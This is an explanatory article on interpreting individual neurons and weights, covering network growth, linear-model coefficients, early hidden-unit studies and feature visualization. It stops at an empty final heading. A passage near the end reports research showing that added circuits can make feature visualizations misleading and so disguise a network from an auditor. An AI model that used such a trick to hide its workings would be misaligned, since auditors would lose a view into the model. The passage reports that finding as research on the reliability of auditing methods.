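# Interpreting individual neurons and weights as neural networks grow more complex

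## Units, weights and the growth of networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learns from examples rather than on rules a programmer wrote. It consists of many small, similar elements, called neurons or units, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Engineers can look up every weight and record every neuron's output, but they usually cannot explain why the network gave one answer and not another.

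Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks reach their decisions. One of its oldest methods is to examine a single neuron or weight and work out what it contributes. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), people understand how a network reaches its decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. A neuron label such as "responds to curves" does not meet this standard until someone has used it to predict something.

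### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights, one for each input. The product w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The bias b is another learned number, which shifts this sum by the same amount for every input. The function f is fixed in advance and must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear steps would reduce to a single weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result y is the neuron's activation.

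A made-up neuron has three inputs, which measure how red, how green and how round a patch of an image is. Its weights are 2, −3 and 1, and its bias is −1. A ripe tomato gives inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, so the sum is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.0, and the activation is 1.0. A green apple gives inputs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so the sum is −2.5 and the activation is therefore zero. Even for a neuron this simple, the label "detector of red, round things" is an approximation, because a flat red wall (0.9, 0.2, 0) still gives an activation of 0.2.

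The neurons in a network form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the outputs of earlier layers. The last layer scores each possible answer, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. A network's depth is the number of layers it has, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, nearly all of which are weights and biases.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images in the 2010s, a unit's weights cover only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at many positions. AlexNet, which made this design famous in 2012, has 96 sets of weights in its first layer. Each set has 363 weights, covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and is applied at 55 by 55 positions. The output is a map of 3,025 activations showing where the pattern those weights detect occurs in the image. A set of shared weights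 and its map are together called a channel, and "a neuron" in an image network usually means a channel.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP layer, which transforms the result for each token separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of the MLP layer, that is, one column of its first weight matrix followed by the nonlinear function, and counts it as firing when its activation is positive. The formula above fits this definition, although many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums.

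Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The network produces an answer for each example, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network performs well. Nobody assigns jobs to the units during this process, so researchers must find out afterwards what each unit does.

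### Asking about a unit, and asking about a weight

Someone who asks what a neuron does can mean at least three things: which inputs give it a high activation, which later units or output scores it raises and lowers and by how much, or what changes when it is removed. Researchers test the last by ablation, setting the neuron's activation to zero or to its average and running the network again. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both the causes of a component's activation and its effects.

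A neuron's importance to the network's answer can change even when its preference and direct contribution stay the same. Suppose the tomato neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.5 to the score for "tomato" and of −0.8 to the score for "cucumber". On the ripe tomato, where its activation is 1.0, it adds 0.5 to the first score and subtracts 0.8 from the second. If the full scores are 3.0 and 0.4, ablating the neuron leaves 2.5 and 1.2, and the answer is still "tomato". On a blurrier picture that activates the neuron just as much, the full scores might be 1.6 and 1.1. Ablating the neuron then leaves 1.1 and 1.9, which changes the answer to "cucumber".

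In a deep network the gap can be wider, because an activation also travels through later layers. If a unit is removed, other units may detect the same thing and make up for the loss, or they may amplify it. Multiplying an activation by its outgoing weights to the output captures only the direct effect, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, measuring the indirect effect requires an intervention. But interventions can put the network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave unusually.

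Weights are fixed once training ends, so anyone can read them without running the network, whereas a unit's activation changes with every input and has to be studied by running the network on data. The −3 in the example means that each extra unit of greenness lowers the sum by three. This interpretation depends on knowing that the second input measures greenness. Inputs are easy to identify in AlexNet's first layer, where they are the red, green and blue values of pixels. In the second layer, each channel has 1,200 weights, which connect it to 48 first-layer channels over a patch of 5 by 5 positions. Each of these weights is only as intelligible as the first-layer channel it connects to. A weight's size can also mislead, since a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero has almost no effect.

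Weights are also far more numerous than units. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters but fewer than ten thousand hidden units, counting each channel as one unit. This may be partly why most research has studied activations rather than weights. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a shortcoming of the field, because the weights carry out the computation and activations are its intermediate results.

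### How competition enlarged networks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. The main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s was the ImageNet challenge. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used them to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The ranking used top-5 error, the share of images for which the right category was missing from the system's five best guesses.

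AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the original paper). GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, won in 2014 with 6.67% (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*). ResNet won in 2015 with 3.57% (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*).

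These winning figures make the individual networks look more accurate than they are. GoogLeNet's entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, while one of those networks on one crop had an error of 10.07%. For a fairer comparison, the table below takes its parameter counts and errors for image networks from the PyTorch software library's page *Models and pre-trained weights*, which lists the accuracy of single networks on single crops. The unit counts for those networks are sums of the layer sizes given in the original papers, with each channel counted once and the output scores left out.

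| Network | Layers | Parameters | Hidden units | ImageNet top-5 error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 8 | 61.1 million | 9,568 | 20.9% | Krizhevsky and colleagues; PyTorch |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 22 | 6.6 million | 7,280 | 10.5% | Szegedy and colleagues; PyTorch |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 152 | 60.2 million | 71,872 | 6.0% | He and colleagues; PyTorch |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48 | 1.5 billion | 307,200 | – | Feldhus and Kopf (units) |
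| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 32 | 8 billion | 458,752 | – | model configuration |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 61 | 1.6 trillion | about 72 million | – | *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) |

The image network GoogLeNet halved AlexNet's error with about a ninth of the parameters. Most of AlexNet's parameters were in its fully connected layers, where each unit has a weight for every unit in the previous layer, and GoogLeNet had no large hidden layers of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues called increasing a network's size the most straightforward way to improve performance, but noted that it makes overfitting (memorising the training examples) more likely and sharply increases the computation required. They instead used a module that applies small and large filters side by side and reduces the number of channels before the large filters, so that these need less computation. They had derived the module from a theory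 about sparse networks, but wrote that it was "still questionable" whether the theory explained its success.

ResNet made it possible to train networks of 152 layers. Until then, extra layers could make a network worse. When He and colleagues compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers, the deeper one had the higher error even on its training images. They added a shortcut that carries a block's input x around the block and adds it to the block's output F(x), so the block has to learn only a correction to x. The shortcut needs no extra parameters, and it reduced the share of images for which the 34-layer network's top prediction was wrong from 28.5% to 25.0%.

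ResNet-152 has about as many parameters as AlexNet but more than seven times as many units. In tests on smaller images, Kaiming He and colleagues found that the more layers a ResNet has, the less any one layer tends to change the signal. This suggests that someone inspecting the parts of a deeper ResNet will find the work spread over more, smaller steps. Transformers inherited ResNet's shortcut connections, and their layers all add to a running vector called the residual stream.

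A network can become more accurate without gaining layers, channels or parameters. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-152, trained with different recipes. The newer set has a top-5 error of 4.0%, compared with 6.0% for the older one.

Language models brought much larger networks. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by the standards of its time, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that each such layer has 384 experts, from which the router picks six for each token, plus one that processes every token, and that each expert has 3,072 neurons. If all 61 layers follow this pattern, the model has 72,145,920 neurons, and each token uses 1,311,744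 of them, less than 2%. The page *deepseek v4 pro* on Glenn Lockwood's website supports this assumption, since it reports that the model dropped the ordinary MLP layers its predecessor had.

Published neuron counts are not always comparable, because they do not all count the same thing. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave AlexNet 650,000 neurons, a higher count than Llama-3.1-8B's, because they counted each channel separately at every position in the image. The 96 channels of the first layer, at 3,025 positions each, contribute 290,400 to that total. If each channel is counted only once, AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional channels and 8,192 units in its two fully connected hidden layers, and Llama has 48 times as many units. Counting Llama's neurons in AlexNet's way would mean multiplying them by the number of tokens in the text, which gives almost 459 million for a thousand tokens. The meaning of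 "layers" also varies, from single layers of weights in the image networks to whole blocks in the transformers.

### Did higher scores cost readability?

The ImageNet ranking did not measure whether anyone could understand the winning model, though some researchers cared about this. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of AlexNet's success, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues believed that learning beats programming for complicated tasks, given enough data and computation. The results supported this view on performance but did not resolve the complaint about insight.

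Larger networks could be harder to understand simply because they have more parts. A person who spent ten seconds on each unit, without a break, would need a little over a day for AlexNet and almost 23 years for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Software can do much of that work, so it matters more whether anyone can still describe what a typical unit does in a newer network. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons. As of late 2026, other researchers sharply dispute this conclusion.

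Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that training a model purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards is the best way to make it both capable and intelligible. Yet many attempts to build in readable activations from the start have reduced performance. This could be because the two goals conflict, or because engineers have put far more effort into performance. The history of scores is consistent with both explanations. Deciding between them requires evidence on whether the changes that raised scores, such as greater depth, shortcuts, gated neurons, experts and larger size, made individual units and weights less readable, and on how far any such loss limits what those parts can explain about a model's behaviour.

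## Reading weights in linear models and small networks

A linear model has no hidden units, so each weight connects one input directly to the prediction:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Statisticians call these weights coefficients and the inputs features. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, describe a coefficient as the change in the prediction per unit change in a single feature. If a model that predicts monthly rent in euros has a coefficient of 12 for floor area in square metres, it adds €12 to the prediction for each extra square metre when the other features stay the same. This increase is the same for every flat, so the coefficient fully describes how the model uses floor area.

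Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum to choose between two answers, such as whether a borrower will default. It converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Each extra unit of a feature therefore multiplies the odds by a constant factor set by its coefficient, and the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. With a coefficient of 0.69, one extra unit doubles the odds, which raises a borrower's risk of default from 50% to 67%, or from 1% to about 2%.

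### When coefficients are readable

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of measurement. If the rent model takes floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the coefficient is about 1.1 instead of 12, but every prediction stays the same. Ranking features by the size of their coefficients therefore requires putting the features on a common scale first, as Liu and Udell note. This is usually done by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. The ranking then depends on the data as well as the model. Floor area will rank low in a city where all flats are about the same size, even if each extra square metre adds as much to the rent there as anywhere else.

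Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (100, −97) then all predict 3x₁ for every example, because each pair adds up to 3. A reader would conclude from (3, 0) that x₂ is irrelevant, from (0, 3) that x₁ is irrelevant, and from (100, −97) that both features have large, opposing effects. No amount of such data can show which interpretation is right.

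Features are rarely identical in practice, but near-copies cause nearly the same problem. If x₂ exceeds x₁ by a small amount d, the weights (3, 0) still predict 3x₁, while (100, −97) predict 3x₁ − 97d. When d is around 0.01, the predictions differ by about 1. If the outcome varies by much more than that for other reasons, a slightly different sample can produce very different weights. The choice of weights matters on new examples where the features differ more. If d is 1, the predictions differ by 97. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which in this case favours (1.5, 1.5). This makes the weights stable, but the even split comes from the penalty and is not evidence that the features matter equally.

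Leaving a feature out can reverse a coefficient's sign. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a model of flu risk, where the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. If vulnerable people get vaccinated and catch flu more often than others, a model without those features will associate vaccination with flu. The coefficient correctly describes how the model uses vaccination, but it doesn't measure the vaccine's effect on flu risk.

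A single coefficient also can't describe a feature's effect if that effect depends on the other features. Suppose two switches, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 when on and 0 when off, and an outcome is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Turning on a switch raises the outcome if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear model gives both switches a coefficient of zero and always predicts 0.5. The switches look irrelevant, although together they determine the outcome. With the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, the model can predict every outcome correctly as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. But the effect of turning on the first switch is 1 − 2x₂, which no single coefficient can express because it depends on the second switch.

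### What one hidden layer changes

A hidden layer can represent such interactions without anyone specifying them in advance. Two ReLU units are enough for the switches, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. But the weights can't be read as directly as a linear model's coefficients.

The size of a single weight becomes arbitrary. The tomato neuron described earlier had an activation of 1.0 on the ripe tomato and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so it added 0.5 to the score for "tomato". If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activation rises to 10, the outgoing weight falls to 0.05, and the neuron still adds 0.5. Its contribution is unchanged on every other image too, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and negative inputs still give zero. Someone searching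 for large weights would notice the weight on greenness at −30 but might overlook it at −3, although the two networks behave identically. This rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two of the neuron's incoming weights, or the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight.

These products suggest a replacement for coefficients. The connection-weight method, which ecologists have used on small networks, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the results. If the hidden units were linear, this would give the exact coefficient. With ReLU units it can fail completely, as in this network with a single input:

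ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−2x) = 2|x|

When x is 3, the first unit outputs 6 and the second outputs 0. When x is −3, the outputs swap. Both outgoing weights are 1, so the products of the weights along the two paths are 2 and −2. These add up to 0, so the method assigns no importance to the network's only input.

The sum is misleading because the two paths are never active at the same time. For positive x, only the first unit is active, and the network is a linear model with a coefficient of 2. For negative x, only the second is active, and the coefficient is −2. In any network with one layer of ReLU units, adding up only the paths through active units gives the correct coefficients for a given input. But ten hidden units allow up to 1,024 combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own coefficients, so no single set of coefficients describes the whole network.

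G. David Garson published another method in 1991 that uses absolute values to keep positive and negative paths from cancelling. In a common version, the analyst multiplies the weights along each path, takes the absolute value, and divides it by the total for all paths through the same hidden unit. An input's importance is the sum of its shares across the hidden units, scaled so that all inputs add up to 100%. For a network that computes 2|x| + ReLU(z), this gives x two thirds of the importance and z one third. The method detects that x matters but gives no sign, so x would have the same score if the network computed −2|x| + ReLU(z). It also ignores how strongly each hidden unit affects the output, because the unit's outgoing weight cancels out when the product is divided by the total. If the outgoing weight for z fell from 1 to 0.001, z would hardly affect the output but would still have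 one third of the importance.

Olden, Joy and Death tested such methods in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks using simulated data* (2004). They knew the true importance of each input because they had generated the data. The connection-weight method's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's did worst. The connection-weight method can work well when each input pushes the output mainly in one direction. It fails for inputs like x in the example above, whose score of 0 looks the same as an irrelevant input's.

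### Inspecting hidden units in the 1980s

Researchers began inspecting hidden units soon after backpropagation made them practical to train. Networks at the time used S-shaped activation functions with outputs between 0 and 1 instead of ReLU, so the exact rescaling described above does not apply to them.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to activate the output units for Colin's aunts. It had 24 input units for people, 12 for relationships, 30 hidden units in three layers and 24 output units. These units were connected by 576 weights, not counting biases.

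Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to each of six first-layer units as white (positive) or black (negative) rectangles, with larger areas for larger weights. The drawings were easy to interpret because only one person's input unit was active at a time, so each weight showed how one person affected the unit, and no other person's weight could offset it. One unit mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data did not mention generations or branches. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female). One of the six units for relationships encoded only the sex of the answer.

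The labels are human summaries. Hinton suggested listing the people for whom the unit is active, to avoid arguing about whether the network understands a concept such as "old". This works for 24 people but is much less practical for a unit that processes photographs or arbitrary text.

Hinton also made the weights easier to interpret by using weight decay, which reduced every weight by 0.2% after each update. A weight could stay large only if it kept reducing the error, so its final size indicated how useful it was. Without weight decay, the network reached a negligible error after 573 passes through the 100 training examples. The weights in the drawings came from 1,500 passes with weight decay. Weight decay also sometimes led two units to develop similar weights, each half the size that a single unit would have needed. As with the pair (1.5, 1.5), two halves have a smaller sum of squares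 than one whole. On four examples held back from training, the network got all four right in one run and three in another.

NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, was much larger. Its standard version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. They plotted the hidden units' activations for each letter of each word and found that a typical input strongly activated about 20% of the hidden units. A few units had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

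Sejnowski and Rosenberg found a clearer pattern in groups of units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they calculated the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units, and used a clustering program to group similar pairings. The program separated vowels completely from consonants. It grouped the vowel pairings mostly by letter, while similarity of sound mattered more for the consonants. They repeated this with three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the groupings were nearly the same. They could not find units in different networks that had the same function, and concluded that researchers should look for stable properties in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

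Many sets of weights for NETtalk performed about equally well, which is a broader version of the problem with correlated features. Individual weights also did not need to be precise. Their average size was 0.8, and random changes of up to 0.5 to every weight had little effect on performance. A correct, detailed description of a unit in one trained network could therefore be of little help in understanding how another trained copy does the same task.

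A smaller network gave more encouraging results. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988), Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to distinguish the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. The networks had 60 input units, which measured the energy in successive frequency bands, up to 24 hidden units, and two output units. A network with 12 hidden units had about 750 weights. They identified features of the signal that hidden units extracted and related them to the patterns in those units' input weights. They could compare a unit's weights with the shape of an echo because the inputs were ordered by frequency.

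The best sonar network classified 90.4% of the test echoes correctly. According to the dataset notes on ibiblio, an online archive, a method that copies the label of the most similar known echo scored 82.7%, and three trained people scored between 88% and 97%. The people may have had an advantage, because the original sound might contain information that the 60 numbers do not preserve.

### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

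NETtalk is also an early example of how much a hidden layer can improve accuracy. A version without hidden units, in which each weight connected a letter directly to a feature of the sound, reached 82% on 1,000 common words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Letters are meaningful inputs, but a letter's pronunciation depends on its neighbours, and a purely additive model handles such interactions poorly.

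In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that the most accurate models are usually complex and hard to interpret. He gave decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman advised choosing the accurate model and then extracting information from it, since a simple model that predicts poorly may give a false picture of the data.

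Breiman also pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. With 30 features, there are over 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model. Several of these models may have almost the same error but lead to different conclusions about which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. This effect weakens the case for interpreting a model's coefficients, even when the model is easy to understand.

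Lipton questioned whether "interpretable" had a single meaning. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with 10,000 named features may be decomposable but is too large to simulate by hand, while a model with three anonymous inputs is simulatable but not decomposable, because its weights have no intuitive meaning. Lipton therefore denied that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, and noted that a compact network can be more transparent than a huge linear model or a very deep decision tree.

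Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) rejected a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin argued that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Rudin also argued from the Rashomon effect that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

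Tests on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as medical or credit records) mostly support Rudin on this narrower claim. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds the results, so a reader can inspect each feature's effect separately even when it is not a straight line. However, Hollmann and colleagues report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that TabPFN, a transformer and a new kind of opaque model for tabular data, outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

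Liu and Udell tested whether an interpretation stays the same when the training data change slightly. On 25 datasets, they trained models on repeated random samples and compared the resulting rankings of features. They lowered accuracy by using smaller samples, and found that more accurate models gave more consistent rankings. When accuracy was high, ranking features by the size of their logistic regression coefficients was the most consistent way to describe a model as a whole. When accuracy was low, the most consistent method was to train XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, and rank the features with SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among them.

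Their measures assess repeatability, so a method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would score perfectly. The accurate models may also have been more consistent partly because the samples were larger. Still, the result shows that an interpretable model is not always the best source of interpretations. If a linear model fits the data poorly, its coefficients may be easy to read but change from one sample to the next.

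### Following a model by hand

Most of this debate relied on intuition about which models people can follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this intuition with 1,000 participants recruited online. One situation they had in mind was a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and find out whether slightly different facts would have changed it.

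Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The inputs had names such as "a" and "b", so subject knowledge could not help. For the logistic regression and the neural network, a worksheet listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results. Participants first calculated the model's yes-or-no answer, then had to give its answer for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on each task. They analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best.

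| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did better than chance on every task except predicting the neural network's answer to a changed input, where their 54% accuracy was not clearly different from guessing. Logistic regression had an advantage over the network when the input changed, but no clear advantage on the original input, perhaps because both worksheets required the same kind of arithmetic. After a change to one input of a logistic regression, a participant can multiply the change by that input's coefficient and add the result to the old total, whereas in a network the change passes through several units, some of which may switch on or off.

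One of the study's questions shows how a reader can use weights and activations together to answer such a problem. Input a falls from −85 to −89 while b stays at −17. In the first layer, two active units have weights of −2.42 and −0.21 on a, so their activations rise by 9.68 and 0.84. The third unit has a positive weight on a and was already inactive, so it stays at zero. The next layer also has three units, all inactive. Two have negative weights on both of the rising units, which pushes their sums further below zero, and the other has weights of zero. All three therefore stay at zero, and the answer remains "no". The reader needs to multiply only in the first layer, but has to keep track of signs and of which units are active.

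The networks were tiny. Slack and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of three units, although this question has two such layers. Some participants still needed more than 30 minutes to calculate a network's answer. All the models classified their test data perfectly, so the networks were no more accurate than the other models despite being harder to work through.

The study tested whether people could carry out a model's calculation and predict the effect of a small change. It did not test whether they understood what the model had learned, and someone can do every step correctly without noticing the general rule. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. Accuracy clearly fell as this number rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within the other two types. People had particular trouble with networks that needed more than about 100 operations.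 No other type of model in the study needed that many, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from the way a network combines them.

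## Finding out what a unit responds to

Hinton could read the weights of the family-tree network because each input unit stood for a named person. In a deep network, most weights connect a unit to other units whose meaning nobody knows yet. Researchers therefore usually start from activations. They run the network on many inputs, note which ones activate a unit strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common.

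### Recording from single cells

Neuroscientists used this approach first. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed electrodes next to single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and showed the cats patterns projected onto a screen. Spots of light had little effect on many cells. One cell began to fire rapidly while the researchers were pushing a glass slide into the projector, and they worked out that it was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge. They later showed that many cells respond to a line or edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field.

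Horace Barlow built a general theory on such recordings in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He proposed that perception depends on a few active high-level cells out of a very large number, that each stands for a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present. Anyone who labels a unit "dog detector" and takes a high activation to mean "almost certainly a dog" is assuming something close to this theory. The theory fits NETtalk poorly, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that network's stable patterns in groups of units.

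An artificial network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit at once, repeat an experiment exactly, and calculate how to change an input so that a unit fires more. But the label they give a unit still depends on which inputs they thought to try, just as Hubel and Wiesel might have missed the edge cells if they had shown only spots.

### The strongest examples in a dataset

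The simplest method needs only the network and a large collection of images or texts. A program runs the network on every item, sorts the items by the unit's activation and displays the top ten or twenty, usually with the responsible patch or token highlighted. A person then looks for a common theme and labels the unit.

Le, Ng and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, and reported in 2012 that one of its units responded to cat faces. Used as a cat detector, the unit was right about 75% of the time on a test set where always answering "no" would have been right about 65% of the time. The "cat neuron" became famous because the network had learned it without labels, but its accuracy was much less impressive than the images that activated it most strongly.

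In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units, known as the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.9%, so this one unit carried nearly all the layer's useful information for this task.

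In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. These images share a topic but no visual pattern, which is close to what Barlow had in mind.

A gallery of top examples covers very little of what a unit does. If a unit fires on 1% of 10 million text excerpts, a gallery of the 20 strongest shows only one in 5,000 of the excerpts it fires on. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic. It fires more weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period, which the label "Titanic" describes poorly.

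The theme can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the language model BERT from each of several datasets, such as Wikipedia, books and questions from a website. The top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear theme, but those from another shared a different one. Someone who had used only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron an incomplete label. They attributed this illusion partly to the datasets, which each contain only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

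### Synthesising an image

Instead of searching a dataset for a strong example, a program can construct one. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, repeating this step:

x ← x + η · ∂s/∂x

In this formula, x is the list of pixel values, s is the unit's weighted sum before the nonlinear function, and ∂s/∂x is how strongly s responds to a small change in each pixel. Backpropagation calculates these effects through all the layers between the image and the unit. The step size η controls how much the image changes at each step. The procedure is called gradient ascent because it follows the gradient towards higher values of s.

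For example, the tomato neuron from the first section has weights of 2, −3 and 1 on redness, greenness and roundness, and a bias of −1. A neutral starting point of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives a sum of −1, so the activation is zero. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.2 to redness, subtracts 0.3 from greenness and adds 0.1 to roundness. The new input, (0.7, 0.2, 0.6), gives a sum of 0.4, so the neuron fires. A program that adjusted the input to raise the activation instead of the sum would get stuck at the start, because small changes to the input leave a ReLU's output at zero when its sum is well below zero.

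In a deep network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used such constraints to produce pictures of curves, fur, eyes and buildings. The pictures partly reflect the constraints, since a different penalty gives a different picture of the same unit.

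Synthesis can help separate features that usually appear together in a gallery's photographs. Photographs of boats nearly always contain water, so the top-ranked ones may not reveal whether a unit responds to the boat or the water. If the synthetic image contains hulls and no waves, the unit more likely responds to the boat.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict a unit's behaviour. They showed participants examples of what activated a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing strongly activating photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The test may have favoured photographs, because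 participants had to make predictions about photographs.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added circuits to a network that made a unit respond differently to synthetic images and photographs. The unit's behaviour on photographs stayed the same, but gradient ascent now produced arbitrary pictures unrelated to that behaviour. Someone could use this trick to disguise a network from an auditor. The researchers also found that ordinary networks, without such circuits, process synthetic images quite differently from natural ones. A picture that activates a unit strongly shows that the unit can respond to that pattern, but natural images are needed to test whether it does so in normal use.

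### Measuring overlap with labelled regions

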